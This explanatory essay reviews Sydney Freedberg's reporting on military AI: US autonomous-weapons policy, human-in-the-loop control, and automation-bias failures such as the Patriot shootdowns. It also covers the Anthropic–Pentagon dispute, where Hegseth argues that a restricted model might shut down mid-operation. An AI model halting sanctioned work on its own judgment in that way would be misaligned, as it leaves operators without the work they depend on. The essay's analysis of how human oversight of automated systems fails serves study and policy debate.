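# Sydney J. Freedberg Jr. on trust, explainability and human judgment in military AI

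## Freedberg's reporting and what US policy says about human control

Sydney J. Freedberg Jr. is a journalist who covers military technology, strategy and policy. He began reporting on defense at *National Journal* magazine in 1997 and has written for the trade publication Breaking Defense since 2011. According to his biography there, he was deputy editor for a decade, focusing particularly on the US Army, and then became contributing editor for cyber, robotics and AI.

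Two of his series are about when soldiers should trust a machine. "The War Algorithm", from 2017, covers how people and AI work together and how that goes wrong. "The 'Killer Robots' Debate", four articles from 2019, covers whether the US military would let software decide to kill, and whether a treaty should forbid it.

### The Third Offset Strategy and "artificial stupidity"

The background to both series was the Third Offset Strategy, the Pentagon's mid-2010s plan to keep its military lead over Russia and China by combining people with AI and robotics. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, championed the plan. Its premise was that a human mind and a machine together are more powerful than either alone.

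In *Artificial Stupidity*, published by Breaking Defense in 2017, Freedberg wrote that people and AI working together are often "stupider than the sum of their parts". As evidence, he cited fatal accidents: the 2009 crash of Air France 447, which killed 228 people; a Tesla crash on Autopilot; and the 2003 shootdowns of friendly planes by Patriot missile batteries. He used "artificial stupidity" to mean both mistakes that an algorithm makes and no person would, such as captioning a photo of a baby with a toothbrush as a boy with a baseball bat, and the failures that follow when people rely on such software.

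The article is typical of how Freedberg works. He went to an AI conference at the Applied Physics Laboratory and quoted two of the speakers. Matt Johnson, a Navy pilot turned AI researcher, thought the field had made little progress on human-machine teaming. Suchi Saria, who studies medical AI at Johns Hopkins, had found that machine-learning software performs worse as soon as conditions differ from its training data. Freedberg then interviewed Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger turned think-tank analyst, who told him that automation outside its bounds goes "from super smart to super dumb in an instant". Many of the sharpest lines in Freedberg's articles come from people like these rather than from him.

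Freedberg relies most on Scharre, who appears in the 2017 article, the 2019 series and again in 2023, often to explain what Pentagon policy means. According to the introduction to Scharre (2023), a commentary on the revised policy, Scharre led the working group that drafted the original in 2012. Freedberg calls him a futurist, a technologist and an analyst but does not mention this role, so readers could not tell that Scharre was interpreting a policy he had helped write. For an opposing view, Freedberg went to Stuart Russell, an AI scientist at Berkeley who campaigns for a global ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and presented his objections alongside Pentagon officials' answers.

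### In the loop and on the loop

Arguments about military AI usually involve two phrases that describe human control. A *human in the loop* must approve a given action, such as firing, before the machine can take it. A *human on the loop* watches the machine act by itself and can stop it.

In Breaking Defense's *Fear & Loathing In AI*, from March 2019, Freedberg explained that the Navy's Aegis system, which tracks possible air threats for scores of warships, normally requires a sailor to press a button before it fires. But the crew can also set the computer to launch interceptor missiles on its own, an emergency option for salvos too large for people to keep up with. In that mode, it could also shoot down an aircraft with people aboard. The ship and missiles are the same in both modes, so it makes more sense to ask how a crew is using a weapon than whether the weapon is autonomous.

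Freedberg added that Aegis is not AI in the modern sense. It is conventionally programmed, deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. He had used the term less strictly in 2017, when he counted an airliner's automation and the Patriot among the failures of AI. The change matters to anyone who cites Aegis's long service to argue that machine learning (software that derives its rules from data) would be equally safe in the same role.

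### Freedberg's reading of the 2012 directive

US policy on these weapons is in Directive 3000.09. Freedberg examined it in the same 2019 article, after an Army advertisement for a targeting aid called ATLAS led to headlines about killing machines. His main finding was that the policy does not forbid lethal autonomous weapons but requires senior officials to approve some of them. The text he read, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), supports this finding, though he gets several details wrong.

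Section 4.c allows three categories of weapon to proceed under ordinary procurement rules. Semi-autonomous weapons may use lethal force because they engage only targets a human operator has selected. Human-supervised autonomous weapons may select their own targets, except humans, but only for the local defense of crewed bases and platforms against very fast or very numerous attacks. Autonomous weapons may apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

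Freedberg lists all three correctly but misapplies a quotation. To show how strictly the policy limits semi-autonomous weapons, he cites a clause against engaging targets that no authorized operator has selected. That clause applies only to weapons on unmanned platforms when communications degrade or fail. His point still holds, because the glossary defines every semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets an operator has selected. But the category is looser than "human in the loop" suggests. The definition also lets software find, track and rank targets and choose when to fire, as long as a person chose the target. It includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on after launch.

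Everything outside the three categories needs the senior review. Freedberg names the reviewers as two deputy secretaries of defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but the two civilians are under secretaries, one rank lower. He also describes the safety and testing rules as something a weapon must meet after the three have approved it. The directive makes those rules the criteria for approval. The officials must be satisfied on five points before formal development and on six more before fielding.

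He is right about the waiver. The deputy secretary may waive every requirement except legal review "in cases of urgent military operational need" if all three reviewers ask, and the directive does not define urgent need. He is also right about "appropriate". Weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive's glossary deliberately leaves that standard undefined. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, cites a 2016 statement in which US diplomats at the United Nations defended the vagueness, arguing that the right level of judgment changes with the environment.

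The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive. When Freedberg used it in a query to the Pentagon, spokesperson Elissa Smith advised him not to report that the department had set requirements in those terms. Scharre called the belief that policy demands a human in the loop "a common misconception" and told Freedberg that the review is "not a red light". Freedberg compared it to a stop sign, where the program halts, officials look around, and the program may then go ahead.

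### The cultural barrier and Russell's reply

The rules did not stop the military from building killer robots, so Freedberg himself attributed its restraint to culture. The US military "isn't developing killer robots because it doesn't want them", he wrote. Every officer and official he had asked over at least eight years wanted AI to help people rather than replace them, and wanted it mainly for jobs such as logistics and maintenance. Work had told reporters in 2015 that the country's greatest advantage was its people.

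Freedberg's reporting has some value because he has long had access to the Army. But it records what officials chose to tell him, and it describes the preferences of whoever was in office at the time. Freedberg acknowledged this weakness himself, noting that policy is not law and that Pentagon leaders can change it on their own.

Russell raised a different objection, that rivals would look at what a program like ATLAS could become and discount what the Army promised to do with it. "The declared intention and the intention are not the same thing," he told Breaking Defense. He thought pursuing partial autonomy would be less of a problem if Washington were also working hard for an international ban on full autonomy, which it was not.

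Freedberg set out Russell's case for that ban in Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones*. Russell argued that full autonomy removes the need for a person behind each weapon, which makes mass killing cheap enough for a small state or a terrorist group. His argument has little to do with machines turning on their makers. He conceded that a treaty could not stop every workshop, but said it would end open mass production, and that inspectors like those who police the chemical weapons ban could look for hidden production. Scharre was less alarmed, because a growing threat also gives people more reason to invest in defenses.

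### What changed in 2023

The Pentagon has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and it published a new version of this one in January 2023. Freedberg covered it in Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023). The directive grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart for deciding whether a weapon needs the senior review, a permanent working group to advise the reviewers, and the AI ethics principles that the Pentagon had adopted in 2020. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association saw the new version as a "green light" because he thought program managers would find it easier to proceed once they knew the steps. Scharre agreed that the old text had no instructions for starting a review. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, called the changes minor and confirmed that the directive prohibits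 no particular weapon and does not apply to early research. Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots criticized it for both omissions.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) widens the exemptions, as Freedberg reported. Supervised autonomous weapons may now defend uncrewed vehicles without senior review, provided they target equipment. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, pointed out to Freedberg that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could pass as defensive, and Freedberg added that enemy tanks, which count as equipment, usually have people inside.

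Freedberg overstated another exemption. He wrote that the human supervisor and the weapon no longer have to be in the same place, and that a weapon cut off from its network, with nobody on site, may still fire. The full clause, which is three words longer than his quotation, covers a weapon "not co-located with the installation" it defends and does not mention the supervisor's location. The exemption still applies only to operator-supervised weapons, which the glossary defines as weapons that let an operator step in and end an engagement. A weapon that nobody could reach would not fit that definition well.

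He also missed a change that supports his own argument about loopholes. In 2012 the three reviewers had to request a waiver together, and it could not cover legal review. Under the 2023 text, any one of the senior officials may request a waiver, and the waiver clause no longer excludes legal review. The practical effect may be small, because another paragraph still requires the armed services to review the legality of every weapon they buy. But Freedberg had considered the waiver a wide loophole in 2019, and his article described it as much the same in both versions when the new text had widened it.

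It was also unclear whether anyone had ever used the review. In 2019 Smith told Freedberg that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it, which Freedberg took as an assurance that secret programs did not already include lethal AI. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treated the same record as proof that the review was rigorous, since it was so demanding that no part of the department had even tried it. By 2023 Freedberg was more careful, writing that either no program had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality to need the review, or officials had waived it for any that did. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), a Pentagon official told campaigners in January 2023 that he could not comment on individual weapons.

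### The policy in late 2026

The argument became public in 2026 through a dispute between the Pentagon, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, and the AI company Anthropic. The Pentagon was already using Anthropic's models widely for intelligence analysis and operational planning. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote that Anthropic would not support mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. He called partially autonomous weapons vital and allowed that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defense. But he argued that today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and that the guardrails such weapons would need do not exist. He wrote that he had offered joint research on reliability and that the department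 had not accepted.

Amodei says the Pentagon would deal only with companies that agreed to "any lawful use" of their models. In March it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's argument, as presented to the court, that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during an operation and cause it to fail. The Pentagon does not claim in either account that current models can be trusted to choose targets alone. The dispute was over who decides whether they may, and a rule of "any lawful use" leaves that decision to statute and the department's own policy, including Directive 3000.09.

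In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. But on September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Anthropic said it was considering an appeal to the full court.

In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the text every year after that. The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which the armed forces depend. It calls for AI that is "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This definition describes a human on the loop, and the memorandum does not use the directive's phrase "human judgment".

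The 90 days ran out in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Tan concluded in July, based on the 2023 text, that the military does not currently authorize offensive fully autonomous weapons. Tan knew of no report of their deployment, but noted that the department had never said directly that it does not authorize them. Tan also found a case that the definitions do not cover, in which a commander sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks, a permissible "specific target group", but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive does not specify whether the drones may hunt the tanks down one by one, or whether the commander's judgment still covers each strike.

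Freedberg's cultural barrier looks weaker than it did in 2019. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth announced the command on September 30, and that a Pentagon memo of November 30 set October 1, 2027 as the date for its first operations. The command's task is to build and field large numbers of cheap unmanned systems. A person can still choose every target for an unmanned system, so the plan does not show that the military now wants machines to choose them. But it does create a large organization whose success will depend on how much its machines can do.

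## Why a human supervisor can fail to stop a machine's mistake

A person in or on the loop is useful only if they notice the machine's mistake in time and know what to do about it. In the second of his 2017 articles on artificial stupidity for Breaking Defense, Freedberg argued that people often can't do this because they cannot switch quickly enough from watching a computer to directing it. He called this fumbling the handoff, the moment when control passes between an automated system and a person.

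In some of Freedberg's cases, the machine hands control to someone who isn't ready. In others, it makes an error while still in control, and nobody steps in. In 2018 he added that operators may know only what the machine shows them, a problem that alertness can't fix.

### Air France 447 and the Tesla crash

On June 1, 2009, Air France 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on autopilot when its airspeed indicators froze. Without that data, the autopilot disengaged and gave the crew full manual control. The junior co-pilot was at the controls, the chief pilot was about to take a nap, and the senior co-pilot had just woken from one. The plane's computers would have overridden a dangerous command in normal flight, but they did not do so in the emergency mode, which the pilots had experienced only in simulations. The junior co-pilot kept pulling back on the stick until the plane stalled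 and fell into the sea, killing everyone on board.

Freedberg emphasized the crew's surprise. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, add that the cockpit produced so many alerts at once that the pilots struggled to recognize the stall, even though one alert was a stall warning. They also describe a concern that automation had left pilots with too little practice flying by hand in difficult conditions. An earlier warning of the handoff would not have fixed either problem. Igor Cherepinsky, who ran autonomy programs at the helicopter maker Sikorsky, told Freedberg that designers hand control back to a person when they don't know how to automate something, even if that person has no chance of succeeding.

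Joshua Brown died in 2016 when his Tesla crashed into a white tractor-trailer while using Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature. The software apparently could not tell the trailer from the bright sky behind it. The car did not brake or give up control, and Brown did not brake either. He habitually drove with his hands off the wheel, and a few weeks earlier he had posted a video of Autopilot saving him from a possible collision with a truck. Scharre told Freedberg that an inattentive supervisor gives only "the illusion of human judgment".

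When Freedberg wrote, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had cleared Tesla of blame, but the agency later became more critical. According to the 2024 report by Kahn and colleagues, it examined nearly a thousand crashes and concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 to add alerts and controls, and four months later the agency opened an investigation that covered the fix. The agency's findings support Freedberg's view that Brown's inattention was predictable and that the designers should have planned for it.

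### The two Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Freedberg's main source was *Patriot Wars* (2017), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) by John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. Scharre wrote the paper's preface and, as Freedberg disclosed, suggested the three case studies for the article. The three men's accounts are therefore not independent, but there is a separate account of the first shootdown from a British inquiry.

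The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives that inquiry's findings. Late on March 22, a British Tornado began its descent toward its base in Kuwait. A Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, and showed it coming directly at the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

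The inquiry found many contributing causes. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than just the ones Iraq was known to have, so an aircraft's ordinary descent could match them. The Tornado's identification system had a fault its crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification system that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it depended on a radio relay through a neighboring battery and lacked a wider picture of the airspace.

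Freedberg wrote that the Patriots were in automatic mode at the time, firing unless a person overrode them. But according to the British summary, the crew launched the missile. The summary calls the battery's operation "autonomous" only in the sense that the battery lacked its normal links to headquarters. The 2024 report by Kahn and colleagues also describes a person confirming a mistaken target in some of the 2003 incidents. Hawley doesn't specify which mode the battery was in when it fired on the Tornado. If the British account is right, the crew was in the loop rather than on it, and a rule requiring human approval would not have saved the plane.

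After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They put the launchers on standby but left the computers in automatic mode. Less than two weeks later, electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant that crews should prepare to fire. But once the launchers were ready, the computer could fire them, and the first one available launched an interceptor. There was no ballistic missile, so the interceptor's seeker searched for a target and found a US Navy F-18. The interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

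Freedberg's 2017 account matches Hawley's except that it leaves out the seeker, so a reader might think the computer had mistaken the F-18 for a missile. His shorter 2018 version, in Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI*, has a more important error. Automatic mode had been on throughout, and the tactical director either did not know this or had forgotten it, but Freedberg wrote that the Army had taken the batteries off automatic mode and that the misunderstood order switched it back on. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unwarranted and an example of hindsight bias.

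### The software from Safeguard

An engineer at Patriot's contractor told Hawley that the firing logic for Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, an early-1970s missile defense system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Freedberg wrote that "much of that software" came from Safeguard, and added that it was still biased toward shooting. Hawley himself complained that automatic mode was nearly all-or-nothing, that operators had few chances to influence a decision, and that it handled ambiguous situations badly.

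Freedberg's explanation of why the change of setting mattered is still good. Almost everything on Safeguard's radar would have been hostile, while Patriot operated among many friendly planes. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a classifier sees 1,000 contacts and flags 98% of the hostile ones and 2% of the friendly ones.

| Hostile share of contacts | Hostile contacts flagged | Friendly contacts flagged | Friendly share of everything flagged |
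|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 931 of 950 | 1 of 50 | 1 of 932 (0.1%) |
| 5% | 49 of 50 | 19 of 950 | 19 of 68 (28%) |

The classifier is equally accurate in both rows, but an operator who approves every flag will fire on one friendly aircraft in the first setting and 19 in the second. The operator needs to know what else is flying nearby to judge how far to trust a flag, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had little information about that.

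### Training or procurement

Hawley put much of the blame on how the Army prepared its crews. When Patriot entered service, the Army advised crews not to use automatic mode. It changed its mind after the 1991 Gulf War, in which it believed Patriot had done well, and then cut both training and the experience level of crews. In a 1992 paper, Hawley warned about overreliance on automation. A technical specialist on the Army's later investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

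Other evidence supports him on training. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied". The British inquiry found that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded in a classified study that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that operators should have played a greater role in choosing targets, according to a summary reported by SpaceNews.

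In *Machine Failing* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the decisive mistakes came much earlier, in how the Pentagon buys software. He describes a "waterfall" process in which officials first set the requirements, a contractor then designs and builds the system, and soldiers try it only near the end, when changing the design costs too much. His best evidence is that people already knew about some of Patriot's faults. Training exercises had revealed its trouble identifying friendly aircraft. Operational tests had shown that it might mistake planes for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the problem or taught operators about it.

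Ding doubts that more experienced operators could have reduced the risk much, because they would have had very little time to overrule the computer and very little information to go on. This goes too far in the Tornado case. The British inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the plane if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. A crew with more reason to doubt the system might have waited. Ding's theory also fits the F-18 case less well, since he accepts that the false missile track was hard to foresee. Ding and Hawley agree on more than this dispute suggests, as both criticize the waterfall approach and Ding cites Hawley repeatedly.

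### When the operator sees only what the machine shows

Freedberg based his 2018 article on an interview with Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, who thought error was as important a danger as malevolence. Danzig wanted designers to build in safeguards from the start because "we can't rely on the human as much as we'd like to think". One reason, Freedberg wrote, is that pilots, ship captains and missile crews now get most of their information from screens, after computers have combined the data from many sensors. If the machine supplies everything a person knows, that person is not an independent check on the machine. Freedberg imagined a cybersecurity AI that wrongly attributes a North Korean attack to Russia. A person would still decide whether to retaliate, but would be deciding whether to attack the wrong country.

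The Tornado is a real example of this, though Freedberg used it to illustrate slow reactions. The crew checked the target by looking for a reply to the identification query. But the lack of a reply was already one of the computer's criteria for classifying a target as a hostile missile, so the check mostly repeated evidence the computer had used. A proper link to headquarters would have given the crew new information.

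This problem has probably grown since 2018. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to help identify targets. With it, 20 people in an Army corps performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. This is much more efficient, but it leaves far fewer people who might notice that something on the screen is wrong. US commanders have reportedly used the system extensively in the war against Iran.

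### ATLAS

The Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System (ATLAS), the Army targeting aid behind the 2019 headlines about killing machines, was meant for armored vehicle crews. In a notice on a federal contracting website, the Army asked for technology to "acquire, identify, and engage targets" at least three times faster than the manual process. Russell told Breaking Defense that this phrase was essentially the UN definition of lethal autonomy. Freedberg explained that the military applies "lethality" to anything that makes a weapon more effective, and that "engage" can mean anything from destroying something to talking to someone. The head of the Pentagon's AI center contacted the Army within hours to prevent bad press, but it was too late. The Army then added a paragraph about legal and ethical standards to the notice without changing the program.

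Freedberg described how the crew planned to use the software in Breaking Defense's *ATLAS*. The software compares data from several sensors, and perhaps several vehicles, and gives the crew a list of "objects of interest". A crew member chooses one, and ATLAS points the gun at it. The gunner then looks through the gunsight and decides whether the object is hostile before firing. The project officer, Bob Stephan, said the gun could not fire unless a soldier pressed a palm switch.

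The engineers listed other safeguards. Crews could turn ATLAS off and add objects to its list or delete them. They would still train mainly to search with their own eyes and ears, and they could look at the same sensor feeds as the software or put their heads out of the hatch. Looking out of the hatch best answers Danzig's worry because it gives the crew information that has not come through the machine.

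The first of Russell's two objections was that the Army could easily remove the approval step, which would make ATLAS "lethal autonomy in all but name". Freedberg began his article by calling ATLAS physically incapable of pulling the trigger, but he later conceded that someone could rig a motor to press the switch. The switch therefore protects against a software fault, but the Army could still bypass it if its policy changed.

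Russell's other objection was automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. Freedberg could easily imagine a soldier under attack firing without looking through the gunsight. Russell wanted crews to identify targets actively instead of waiting for the machine.

In Military Times in March 2026, the software engineer Mikey Dickerson gave an example of approval becoming a reflex. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s, often stopped with unclear error messages, and its operators got used to pressing a key to continue, sometimes dozens of times a day. When real malfunctions occurred, they pressed the key as usual. Six patients received overdoses, and three of them died. An ATLAS gunner would be better placed than these operators because a gunsight shows more than an error message, but only if the gunner had time to use the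 sight.

Scharre thought small choices would affect how carefully soldiers used the software. They would probably shoot when they shouldn't if the screen marked objects with bright red crosshairs, or if instructors taught crews to trust the software over their own judgment. They would be more careful if the screen outlined objects in yellow and they knew they could face a court-martial for every dead civilian or friendly soldier. This is plausible, but Freedberg gives no experimental evidence for it.

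### Do the remedies work?

Hawley argued that more automation requires more skill from operators, because they must understand a complex system well enough to know when it is wrong. He wanted crews to train longer, with difficult cases instead of rote drills, so that they would learn from experience when to trust the system.

Experiments give this some support. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. (Michael Horowitz was also the official in charge of the Pentagon's weapons directive in 2023.) Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds they had ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds they then received advice, which might be right or wrong,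 and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst.

Among people who received AI advice, those with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20% of the time. This rose to 25% for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. People seem to become more willing to defer to a machine when they know a little about AI, then less willing when they know a lot. But changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, because the advice was often right. The study's measure of background combined quiz questions, programming experience and having heard about AI in the news, which is far from Hawley's idea of expertise. Skill at the task itself is closer. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

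In a 2026 study, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison covered the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the civilians in 9.0%. Those totals include trials in which the advice was correct. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences.

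This is encouraging, but it does not show that military training was the cause. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the civilians in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets also came from a single selective institution. The study reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but I would not rely much on this figure.

The paper says that in these trials the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but the 516 cadet trials are about as many as one would expect if every easier round with AI advice were included. If so, many of the people who "rejected" correct advice had been right from the start.

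The cadets' results also bear on Scharre's point about training. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6% when it said testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. But the survey assigned right and wrong advice at random, so advice from an "extensively tested" adviser was no more likely to be correct. An army that tells its crews to trust a system, as the US Army did with Patriot, can therefore expect them to trust it whether or not it is reliable.

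Neither experiment tested whether people notice a problem when the machine gives no warning, which was Brown's situation in the Tesla. The participants also did not have to stay alert for hours. Hawley doubted that training could solve this problem, because people are very poor at sustained monitoring.

Matt Johnson, a speaker at the 2017 AI conference, wanted to change the job instead. He argued that designers should stop trying to make machines independent of people and build "an interdependent system that works with me". Cherepinsky's version was a computer that is always on, like a copilot. It would monitor the pilot even during manual flight, and in a crisis it would return tasks only when it detected that the pilot was ready. This directly addresses the handoff on Air France 447, but the computer would need a reliable way to judge readiness. It would also have to keep the plane flying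 until then, which on Flight 447 would have meant flying without airspeed data. Cherepinsky was describing his own company's product, and Freedberg reported no test results for it.

More human involvement is not always safer. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after reporting that it was descending toward them. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown it climbing. Ding partly blames the display, which did not show how quickly altitude was changing, so operators had to work this out during combat. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives an example of the Navy deliberately leaving control to a computer. During a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick because the computer sets the plane's angle more reliably than they can. The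 pilots still monitor the launch closely, and they know in advance which part of the flight the computer controls.

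## What explainability and human approval cost in performance and speed

In the third of his 2017 Breaking Defense articles on artificial stupidity, Freedberg warned that people might trust machines too little, whereas most of the failures described so far came from trusting them too much. If software is too complex, opaque or unpredictable for its users to understand, he wrote, "they'll just turn it off and do things manually". But people can't respond to a cyberattack in microseconds or coordinate a defense against a massive missile strike in real time. He thought a military that switched off its AI while Russia and China kept using theirs might be disarming itself.

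He found two organizations that had given up some capability to get software people would trust.

### IARPA's bargain

Jason Matheny was director of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Intelligence analysts can't brief their bosses on a conclusion they can't explain, so when IARPA held a contest for analysis software, it required every entry to explain its reasoning in plain English. Matheny said this took about half the researchers' effort and irritated them. In most cases they had to give up the best deep neural networks for kernel-based methods, which analyze a new case by its similarity to known ones and are easier to explain. The resulting tools performed 20–30% worse than the leading software, but analysts used them.

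Whether the explainable tools were worth the lost performance depends on how much more the analysts used them. Suppose a tool's value is its performance multiplied by how much people use it. An explainable tool with 80% of the opaque tool's performance breaks even when analysts use it 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as much. At 70% of the performance, they must use it 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as much. If half the analysts would have used the opaque tool, between 63% and 71% must use the explainable one for it to break even. If more than 80% would have used the opaque tool, the explainable one can't match its value even if every analyst uses it.

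If, as Matheny implied, analysts would not have adopted an opaque tool, IARPA was right to give up performance for explainability. But he gave no usage figures, and Freedberg did not report what "performance" measured. The formula also treats every use as a benefit, although an analyst who accepts a wrong answer would have done better without the tool.

### One failure in a billion hours

Igor Cherepinsky, the Sikorsky engineer who wanted a computer copilot that is always on, had a stricter goal for the company's MATRIX automated helicopter. He aimed for one failure per billion flight hours, "the same probability as the wing falling off". Ordinary autopilots are allowed to fail much more often because designers assume a competent pilot will take over, the handoff that went wrong on Air France 447.

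Flight testing alone can't prove a failure rate as low as one per billion hours. If failures happen at random at that rate, the chance of flying T hours without one is e^(−T/1,000,000,000). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no worse, testers need a failure-free run so long that a system failing at that rate would get through it only 5% of the time. That requires T = 1 billion × ln 20, or about 3 billion hours. A thousand helicopters flying day and night would need about 340 years.

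Sikorsky therefore needed software that engineers could check by examining it. Cherepinsky chose deterministic software instead of machine learning, which he said "cannot be verified and certified". He had tried machine learning in the company's flying laboratory, though, and hadn't given up on it.

He needed more than repeatability, which a neural network can also provide once trained. The larger advantage of conventional software is that engineers can trace each rule to a requirement and work out what it will do across a range of inputs. But this only shows that a program does what its designers specified. Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad, so a computer that applied them perfectly would still have misclassified the British Tornado.

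### Explaining, testing and predicting

Freedberg grouped explanation, testing and predictability together under trust. An explanation gives the reason for a particular output. A test measures how often outputs are right in the conditions tested. A system is predictable if its user knows beforehand when it will do well and when it will fail. A soldier deciding whether to rely on a machine mostly needs to predict it, and explanations and tests are useful as far as they help with that.

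Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary behind the Third Offset Strategy, wanted commanders to see enough tests to be convinced that a machine would meet their expectations "reliably and repeatedly". He also imagined a machine reporting to a four-star commander that his plan had a 99% chance of failing, a warning few captains would dare to give.

But a warning like that is hard to test. Pfaff (2026) explains in *Fighting with Data*, an Army War College monograph, that when software labels an object as a tank, a person can check the label against the sensor data. No one can check a plan this way, even afterwards, because a plan that failed may have been the best available and one that succeeded may have rested on a spurious correlation. Richard Danzig, the former Navy secretary, told Breaking Defense in 2018 that carmakers can test their software on public roads, but a military can't fully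 reproduce what an enemy will do.

Trying to explain a system can also reveal what ordinary tests miss. From 2017 to 2021, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA ran a program on explainable AI. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes how one of the program's teams trained an AI to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The AI played about as well as a person, and sometimes moved toward an enemy and then turned away at the last moment. The team tried to explain such moves by working out what the AI would have done if, say, the enemy had not been there, but they couldn't get a sensible answer. When they then removed enemies or marked parts of the board as already visited, the AI's score plummeted. It had memorized good moves for the situations it usually met without learning a general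 rule. This hadn't shown in normal games because they were so much like its training.

People may also think they can predict a machine because it seems human. David Hanson, whose company makes expressive robots such as Sophia, told Freedberg that humanlike AI would communicate better and so be more useful. He thought it would also be smarter, because the human mind is the best model of intelligence we have, and safer, because people could teach it to care about them. He thought AI that developed out of sight in computer networks might become alien and indifferent.

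Freedberg agreed that AI needs to communicate as people do, but he thought imitating humanity wouldn't make it human. People already attribute human thoughts to their pets, he wrote, and even a squid is much closer to us than an AI is. For soldiers, his objection matters more than his point of agreement, because they can't tell from a friendly voice when the system will fail. Druce and colleagues found that mistaken expectations are also hard to change. The experienced players in their later study had learned many badly wrong ideas about how an AI behaves from commercial video games.

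### The soldiers who kept interrupting

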